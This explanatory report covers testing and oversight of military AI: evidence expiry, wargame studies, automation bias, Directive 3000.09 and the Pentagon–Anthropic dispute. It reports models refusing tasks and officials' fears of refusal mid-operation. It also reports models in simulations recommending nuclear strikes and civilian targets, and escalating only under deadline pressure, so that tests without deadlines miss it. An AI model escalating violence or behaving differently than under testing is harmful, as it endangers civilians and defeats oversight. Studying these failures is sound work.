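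Evidence also needs an expiry date, or a condition that ends its validity, and a named person responsible for renewing it. Nuclear regulators review power stations periodically, and American regulators let medical device makers get advance approval for a limited range of changes. For a military agent, the conditions that end validity might include a new tool, a measured change in behaviour or a change in the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field an agent should be a continuing one, because some evidence can only come from watching it in use.

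One way to check whether an agent has changed in use is to keep a frozen copy of it from when it passed its tests, give both versions some of the same live inputs, and compare the results. This wouldn't reveal that the government had changed its aim, because both versions would still have the old objective. Somebody has to specify separately that the test results expire when the objective changes.

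Nobody yet knows how much an agent's behaviour must change before a force should retest or withdraw it, and Richard and colleagues consider this the main unresolved issue. Their review rests on public documents and about a dozen interviews with people the researchers knew, so it may miss classified programmes that have already filled some of the gaps. They ran no tests, so their conclusion that agents weaken all eight assumptions is mostly inferred from how agents work. Many of the remedies come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them for military command.

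### Who tests military AI in the United States

These methods all need skilled testers. In the American system, programme offices and contractors test a product while they develop it. Each military service's operational test agency then tries the product with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major programmes and reports to Congress. The Pentagon's AI office adds guidance on testing AI.

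In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support, and expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year. He said the office had taken on redundant work that the law didn't require. The services kept their own test agencies, but the order halved the staff of the office best placed to contradict a service that wants its new system approved.

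Demand for testing has grown since then, partly because of Hegseth's 30-day rule for new commercial models. In June 2026 the department also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. If developers released one model a month and a thorough test took three months, the force would have replaced each model twice by the time its test report arrived. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing on the war with Iran relays experts' warnings that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, test facilities and evaluation processes to verify such fast-changing systems independently.

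The law still provides some protection. Congress requires operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute. But that rule suits tanks better than software that developers update every few weeks, which has no obvious moment of full production. The Pentagon also can't rely on developers alone to test their models. Richard and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026.

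Written mission envelopes become more useful when there are fewer testers. One person can compare an envelope with a new order in an afternoon and identify the claims that need retesting. If the original testers recorded only a pass, that person must first work out what they meant by it.

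## Whether unclear aims make AI advice more escalatory

Testers of military AI also need to know whether a system's advice could escalate a war beyond what the government using it intended. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. Unclear aims can cause escalation without AI, so AI adds to the danger only if it makes escalation worse than human staffs would on their own.

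### How unclear aims escalate a war without AI

A vague aim gives the enemy reason to assume the worst. Suppose the attacking government in the invented war says only that it wants "a secure strait". The enemy government has to guess whether the attacker will stop once ships can pass or go on to overthrow it. The enemy can hold back or mine the strait, and the table shows what it would lose by each choice.

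| | Attacker wants safe passage | Attacker wants to overthrow the government |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 100 |
| **Mine the strait** | 30 | 60 |

If q is the probability that the attacker wants to overthrow the government, the enemy's expected loss is 10 + 90q if it holds back and 30 + 30q if it lays mines. Mining has the lower expected loss once q is above one-third, so the enemy may escalate even if it thinks an overthrow is unlikely. The attacker may then take the mines as proof of hostile intent. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that leaders' biases often turn harmless beginnings into spirals of hostility like this. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) later tested his idea on language models.

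Unclear aims also leave leaders without a stopping point. A force ordered to "degrade" a navy can always degrade it further. Its staff will prepare the next day's strikes by default, so the strikes will continue unless somebody argues that the force has done enough.

New aims also bring new targets, as happened in the war with Iran once the Strait of Hormuz closed. In the Korean War, an older and much bloodier case, UN forces had largely achieved their original aim of driving the North Korean army out of the South by the end of September 1950. The United States and its allies then decided to unite the country and sent troops north. China entered the war within weeks, and the fighting lasted until 1953, ending close to where it had begun. Historians disagree about whether China would have stayed out if the troops had stopped at the old border.

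But clear aims aren't always safer. An attacker that announces it will overthrow the enemy government raises q to 1. A clear promise to stop once safe passage is secured lowers q only if the enemy believes the promise. Any test of whether clarity prevents escalation therefore has to compare clear and unclear aims that are equally ambitious.

### What AI could add or take away

AI might reduce some of these dangers. Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that language models can read far more than a staff can and can help planners run many more simulated wars. Their example is an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model replies in minutes, the officer has hours left to ask what each option is meant to achieve. Better analysis could also show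 that an enemy fleet is moving to protect its own coast, which would remove one reason to strike it.

Elbaum and Panter warn that the speed and lack of emotion that people praise in AI may be weaknesses in a crisis. Leaders sometimes avoid war by slowing down and imagining how the other side sees things.

Asking a model for more options could also make escalatory advice more likely to appear. Suppose a model proposes bombing the enemy's capital in 1% of its answers. An officer who asks for one option has a 1% chance of seeing that proposal, while a staff that collects 50 has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). If it appears, anyone who already favoured the idea has a written case for it.

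A model's written case for escalation may also be persuasive. The models in Payne's simulation produced about 780,000 words of reasoning across 21 games. In one game, GPT-5.2 described a plan for several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A commander with a clear aim can check such an argument against that aim, but almost any fluent argument will fit an aim like "restore security".

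The US military is already buying such tools. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts including Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded to a team of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. The Pentagon wants Thunderforge to draft operational plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames.

### The first simulations

Two experiments from 2024 prompted much of the alarm about escalation. In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated crises between eight countries. In each run, a single model controlled all eight countries, which had their own histories and objectives, and chose their actions from a list of 27 on each of 14 simulated days. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

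According to Elbaum and Panter's summary of the results, every model escalated at first, none had de-escalated by the end, and nobody could find a pattern that predicted the sudden jumps in escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model whose developers had not trained it further on human judgments of its answers, so it is an unlikely choice as a military adviser, but the other four models also escalated.

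In the second experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. The comparison with people is valuable because, without it, a high rate of escalation might come from the model or from a scenario in which most people would escalate. None of the four later studies described here includes such a comparison.

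### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One resembled the United States in the early Cold War, with better technology and more warheads, and the other resembled the Soviet Union, with a much larger army. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one.

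The models chose from written descriptions of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models never saw. All-out conventional war was 100, a single nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000.

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

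| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Win rate: Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 33% |
| **Win rate: GPT-5.2** | 0% | 75% |
| **Win rate: Gemini 3 Flash** | 25% | 38% |
| **Average action: Claude Sonnet 4** | 187 | 198 |
| **Average action: GPT-5.2** | 78 | 200 |
| **Average action: Gemini 3 Flash** | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive but barely changed the other two models. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Win rates are a poor guide to how escalatory a model is. Claude's win rate fell sharply under deadlines although its behaviour barely changed, because three of its four losses were to the more aggressive GPT-5.2.

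The forecasts failed when they mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to winning a turn before the deadline and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won. An AI military adviser that forecasts from past behaviour could give a commander similar false reassurance just before the enemy runs out of time.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or above. This figure probably overstates nuclear use slightly because it includes some threats against cities, which Payne ranked above a single nuclear strike. Strategic nuclear war broke out three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, which the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum.

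No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. The mildest action taken, sending all forces back to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but his rules discouraged concessions, and people who wanted to win under them might not have conceded either. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much more escalatory its action was, so a model that proposed a ceasefire lost ground unless its opponent was equally mild. Threats against cities also won less territory until either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the models had a reason to use one.

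### Did a vague objective make the models more aggressive?

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Four scenarios had deadlines, and two of them also threatened the country's survival. In one, the opponent was preparing a nuclear attack, and whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other, the enemy was plotting to overthrow the model's government, and the text included the words "all options must be considered".

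| Deadline scenario | GPT-5.2's highest action against other models |
|---|---|
| Race for mineral deposits | 450–725 |
| Military standoff over a vital territory | 850–950 |
| Plot to overthrow the government | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a nuclear first strike | 950–1,000 |

Each range covers only two games, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even in the race for minerals, where its country's survival was not at stake. A deadline may be enough to lead it to use nuclear weapons, and a threat to survival may lead it to escalate further.

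The race for minerals also had the clearest objective in the tournament. The side with more territory on turn 15 would win all the deposits. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it launched a nuclear strike and won. The clear objective may have contributed to the escalation.

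The games without a deadline come closer to testing a vague objective. Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, with territory or power as a possible stand-in, but didn't state this in the simulation. Without that guidance, the models set different priorities. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.2 put avoiding nuclear war ahead of regaining territory, while Claude accepted a high risk of escalation to avoid looking weak. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (a score of 125). Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns of the same scenario.

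These few games suggest that a vague objective may make a model's advice depend more on tendencies it acquired in training, rather than making every model more aggressive. If so, a government that hasn't settled its aim could get cautious or reckless advice depending on which company supplied the model. This is an inference, because Payne designed the tournament to compare models and scenarios, not clear and vague objectives.

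Payne suspects that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, so enough pressure could overcome the reluctance. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Whatever the cause, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have called it restrained.

### The same question asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which uses single questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, then turned them into 9,514 prompts by naming different countries and adding sentences. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

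In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Each model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Choosing at random would have given 40%. Almost all of these answers were threats, since every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

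The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These mixed prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. An officer who asks once sees a confident recommendation and can't tell whether the next run would contradict it. Asking five times can reveal that the model has no settled answer, which is a useful warning when the government has no settled answer either.

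Consistency doesn't make a model safe, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models, giving the same answer all five times on 72% of the escalation prompts. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of pressure by adding two sentences to some prompts. One said that the situation endangered the state's survival, and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together they raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly. Because the sentences always appeared together, the results don't show whether the models reacted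 to the threat or to the mention of a nuclear strike.

The country the model was advising mattered more. On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of answers, a quarter of those for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But Elbaum and Panter report that in an earlier study by Jensen and others, which asked about foreign policy in general, models acted most aggressively when playing the United States or Britain. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to generalise from either study.

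The fixed menu of options probably also affected the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, only one of the alternatives they proposed had a nuclear element. The alternatives mostly combined the listed options or added conditions to them, as in diplomacy backed by pressure, and a real staff officer could ask for a plan like that from the start.

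### What a different prompt can do

Elbaum and Panter think simple precautions can control much of the problem. They repeated a version of the 2024 experiment with eight countries, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They changed one thing at a time and ran each variation ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
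|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. The instruction was fewer than 50 words long, and an officer with no technical training could add it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

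The experiment is stronger evidence that a prompt can change a model's behaviour than that it can solve the problem of escalation. It tested one small model, and even the best versions still escalated over the 14 days. It also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so in the invented war a model could get an excellent score by leaving the navy in port while the strait stayed closed. Since GPT-5.2 lost its restraint under a deadline, testers should check whether the instruction still works when a model is losing and short of time.

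Reducing randomness makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which removes many of the wild suggestions. But if that answer is a bad one, an officer will also get it more often. Reducing randomness can also hide disagreement between runs, which would have warned the officer that the model had no stable answer.

The instructions are more relevant to unclear aims. A summary of what scholars know about escalation had little effect, while a direct request to think about de-escalation more than halved the escalation score. That request in effect adds a purpose to the prompt. If the government hasn't decided how much risk it will accept, the officer writing the prompt chooses that purpose, and whoever takes the next shift may delete the request.

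### Civilian targets in later turns

Drinkall studied which targets models chose to attack. He ran 90 simulations of an air war among six unnamed countries, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. Each country could take up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on infrastructure that both soldiers and civilians use, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

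LLaMA chose at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7%. Such strikes violate the principle of distinction, but they were a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, out of up to 252 actions, while random choices would have produced about 42. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options they were given were strikes.

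The trend over time matters more for unclear aims. Drinkall gave each civilian or shared target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A war without a stopping point might produce this rise, as each side runs through the milder options and moves on to worse ones. But the models may also have been retaliating for earlier strikes, or imitating the violence in the record of previous turns. To find out, researchers would need to rerun the same war with an aim the countries could achieve and see whether the strikes stopped.

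### From simulated leaders to human staffs

Many of the models in these studies played leaders whose orders took effect at once. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models gave recommendations, but no official read them. A military adviser's proposal has to pass review by an officer, a lawyer and a commander. They would surely notice a suggestion to use nuclear weapons, but they might miss a second port added to the target list or a plan that continues for a week after the strait is open. The headline results of the two largest studies concern nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about the smaller steps that a busy staff is more likely to approve.

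Developers have also released newer models since these experiments. These could be more restrained or more aggressive than those tested, and a military version with its own instructions, documents and tools could differ from both. The percentages therefore describe particular products that armed forces may no longer use. The experiments also found that different models, and sometimes the same model on a second try, give different advice about the same crisis, and that finding will probably hold for longer.

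### The missing experiment

None of the four recent studies varied the clarity of the objective. An objective can be clear even under a deadline or a threat to survival. "Take the port by Friday" is both urgent and clear, and a government fighting to survive can know exactly what it wants. A deadline also supplies an end point, which a vague aim lacks.

A proper test would give models the same crisis, intelligence, legal limits and time, and change only the statement of the aim. It would have to vary the aim's ambition separately from its clarity, or researchers might mistake the effect of a modest aim for the effect of a clear one. The four basic versions for the invented war could be these:

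| | Clear | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | Get 30 merchant ships a day through the strait for a month, then stop | Make the strait safer |
| **Ambitious** | Replace the enemy government, then withdraw | End the threat from the enemy state |

A fifth version would order the model to destroy the navy and bring the enemy to talks, without saying which comes first. A sixth would switch from one of these aims to the other halfway through. The model should be free to write its own plan or ask what the government wants, since asking may be the best response to a vague order.

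Researchers would also need to decide beforehand what the government really wanted in each version, and score every plan against it. Otherwise a model that did nothing would look like the safest adviser. They should record how much force the model proposed, whether it kept proposing strikes after achieving the aim, and how much its answers varied. Payne's games are weak evidence that vague aims mainly increase the differences between models. If so, the average level of force might not change.

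Testing the model alone would show only how it responds to a vague aim. To learn whether AI makes vague aims more dangerous, researchers would also need to compare how often human staffs choose to widen the war, with some staffs receiving the model's advice and others working without it.

| | Clear aim | Vague aim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff without AI** | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| **Staff with AI** | 12% | 26% | 14 points |

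In these invented results, vague aims cause some escalation with or without AI, and AI adds a little even when the aim is clear. Combining the two adds 14 − 6 = 8 points beyond their separate effects. The researchers would need about 640 independent decisions in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual significance level. That would be a lot for a staff college, though scoring each plan on a scale instead of as yes or no could reduce the number.

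The version without human participants would be much easier to run. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts, so another team could add clear and vague aims to the 76 escalation scenarios and test current models on them.

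## Who can correct or stop a system in use

Experiments on models can't establish how a system will behave in a particular war, so armed forces also need post-deployment control, which is the ability to supervise, restrict, correct or withdraw a system after fielding it. Operators and the commanders and officials who approve systems have some of this control, while suppliers, courts and legislators have a little. A change in war aims causes a different problem for each group.

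### The officer at the screen

The best-known problem for operators is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. It leads people to follow bad recommendations and miss things the machine didn't flag.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, and some had a computer that also monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students working without it. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although other instruments contradicted it.

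In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report a much larger experiment on a more military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse at supervising AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so finding out would require testing officers.

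The bad advice in these experiments was factually wrong, so a careful person had some chance of catching it. A change of aim can make advice bad even when its facts are correct, such as a recommendation to strike a real missile boat when the government wants talks. Eliminating an officer's automation bias wouldn't help, because the image doesn't show that the strike no longer serves a purpose.

Operators can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of automated help, then took the help away. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. An officer who has spent a month approving a planner's convoy routes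 may similarly forget why the routes avoid certain waters. He will need that knowledge when the aim changes and he has to judge a plan unlike any he has approved.

Shorter review times make both problems worse. In an imagined case published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, an allied force's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. Part of that time goes to asking whether Australian or allied standards apply, because nobody settled this beforehand. An officer who also wondered whether the strike still served the war's aim would have to consider that within the same 90 seconds.

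Faster software can also give people more time to decide. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Suppose a missile boat stays in port for 40 minutes, and a report on it takes 25 minutes to reach the officer who must decide whether to strike it. He has 15 minutes left, but if the report arrives within seconds, he has almost 40. His superiors can let him use the extra time to think, or they can send him more targets.

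### Why approval rates reveal little

The rate at which operators approve the software's recommendations is almost useless alone as proof that they are in control, though a force might publish it for that purpose. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are sound and ten are mistaken. A careful officer rejects eight of the mistakes and, by misjudgment, two sound recommendations. An inattentive officer who rejects ten at random to look conscientious has the same 90% approval rate.

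Now suppose the government switches to seeking talks, and 40 of the 90 sound recommendations would damage them.

| | Mistakes approved, out of 10 | Approval rate before the change | Approval rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful officer who knows the new aim** | 2 | 90% | About 50% |
| **Careful officer whom nobody has told** | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| **Inattentive officer** | 9 | 90% | 90% |

A rate that stays at 90% after the aim has changed is therefore a warning, but it doesn't identify the fault. The officers may be inattentive, or they may be working carefully towards last week's aim. There may also be no fault, if staff have already reset the ranking program to fit the new aim.

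### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Commanders and officials decide which systems operators have. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The current text replaced a 2012 version, and Breaking Defense reported that it clarified the approval process without imposing major new limits.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions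 against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input. Operators also need clear procedures for switching its functions off.

Some weapons don't need the senior review, including supervised defences that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt.

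A modified weapon needs a new review, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those of the approved version. A new war aim triggers a review only if it leads to one of those changes. The table applies the rule to an autonomous weapon that officials approved for hunting warships in open water.

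| Change in the invented war | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| The aim is now an open strait, but the weapon hunts the same warships in the same waters | Probably not |
| Commanders want it to attack fishing boats that lay mines | Probably, because the targets are new |
| Commanders move it into a crowded shipping lane | Probably, because the environment is new |
| The aim is now talks, and nothing about the weapon changes | No |
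| Staff change the weights in a ranking program | No, because the program is not a weapon |

The answers are only probable because officials must decide what counts as a substantial difference. The rule also refers to "modified versions", so a lawyer might argue that an unmodified weapon with a new mission needs no review. The armed services must separately watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The Pentagon's test director, whose office Hegseth has cut by half, sets the standards for collecting data after a weapon is fielded.

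The Pentagon can defend what looks like a serious gap in the fourth row. The directive exists to prevent unintended attacks, and a weapon that sinks a warship during negotiations has hit its intended target. The commander is responsible for recalling the weapon and can do so in minutes. Three senior officials would take much longer, and if they had to review every weapon whenever the political situation changed, troops might lose weapons they needed. This defence works as long as the commander knows about the negotiations.

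### Software that only advises

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it requires no senior review of Maven, planning models or agents that draft orders, no matter how much they influence what the force attacks. The directive repeats the department's 2020 principles for AI, under which every AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and testers should assess it within those uses. A staff could cite that principle when a new aim brings a new use, but it doesn't name anyone who must approve the change.

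CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Much of the software that matters most when aims change would then need review. This could also overwhelm the reviewers, because a substantially different algorithm is one of the triggers for a review, and suppliers update algorithms far more often than they redesign missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

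Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Australia to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. The Cove suggests that Australia specify when an updated or replaced model in a decision-support tool needs a new review. Such a rule would cover a change of supplier but not a change of aim, because the model would stay the same.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. A yearly review would help the policy keep up with technology, but it would do little in a war like the one with Iran, in which Trump changed his stated aims several times within six months.

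A recent memorandum on defences against drones may show what the department wants from such rules. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons when they refuse a request. The armed services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This makes sense for drone defence because a base will want to stop incoming drones under almost any aim. If the department applied the same rule to a ranking program, staff would have to decide whether a new political aim counts as a material change, and under pressure to avoid delay they would probably decide it doesn't.

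Civilian agencies have a similar problem. The Department of Homeland Security now tells its offices to share AI models with one another. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that one office will adopt a model that another built and reviewed for a different mission.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon's largest public commitment to overseeing AI agents concerns Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's January memorandum. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, according to Richard and colleagues. When the department launched the project in June 2026, it promised testing and oversight during both development and fielding.

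Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the agents as long as they only present options, so the promise of oversight matters more for them than for a missile. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. An agent that adapts and delegates work to other agents becomes harder for its supervisor to understand. Delegation also speeds up activity, leaving less time between a failure and its consequences. The researchers didn't assess how to prove that a person can supervise such a system, partly because that requires experiments with people, which their collection of testing practices doesn't include. They add that without a stable record of an agent's performance, nobody can judge how far an operator should rely on it.

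A new aim makes that record less useful. An officer may have learned over two months that the agents' options for finding warships are usually good. If the government then wants talks, he has no experience of their options for putting pressure on the enemy without driving it away from talks. He may trust them just as much anyway, because the screen looks the same. Unlike the users of a missile already at sea, commanders can change an agent's instructions or suspend it centrally. The department could make its promise much more useful by naming the person who must do so when the commander's intent changes.

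### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Suppliers can try to control the use of their products through contracts. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the main test of whether the government will let them.

The US Department of War began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic was one of four companies to win contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

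Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes two exceptions that Anthropic asked for. Anthropic would not allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable and thought such use would endanger American troops and civilians. It also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which it regards as a violation of fundamental rights.

The Pentagon argues that the government, not a company, should decide which lawful uses it needs. Voters can remove a government, and courts and Congress can check it, but a supplier's managers answer mainly to shareholders. A restriction that looks harmless in peacetime may also matter in an unforeseen war. Officials feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also said on CNBC on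 20 November that many of the department's suppliers develop weapons and couldn't rely on a model whose terms forbid that work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Michael described wider restrictions than Anthropic's two exceptions. He said the company's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications", although Claude had served as a reasoning layer within Maven during the war with Iran. He may have been describing other terms, or the two sides may read the same terms differently.

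Anthropic's defenders can reply that manufacturers often know the limits of their products better than buyers do. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose whom to kill has reason to write that limit into the contract, and a government that disagrees can buy a different model. The Pentagon did so, and by 1 May it had agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other companies for use on classified systems.

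But the government also acted against Anthropic itself. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology at once, though he gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He also declared no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

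The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude to support its operations. Given the phase-out period, the continued use didn't necessarily breach the order. It weakens the claim that the model was too dangerous to keep, although officials could answer that replacing a tool mid-campaign is dangerous too. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

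### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| **Does the law require a hostile motive?** | Yes, the court held | No, the court held |
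| **Early ruling** | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| **Final ruling** | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |
| **Position in early December** | Blocked | In force; request for a rehearing pending |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech and due process rights, as well as administrative law. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin considered the designation unlawful retaliation. She also blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

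The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon in wartime. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it found the designation reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded it: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required a malicious motive.

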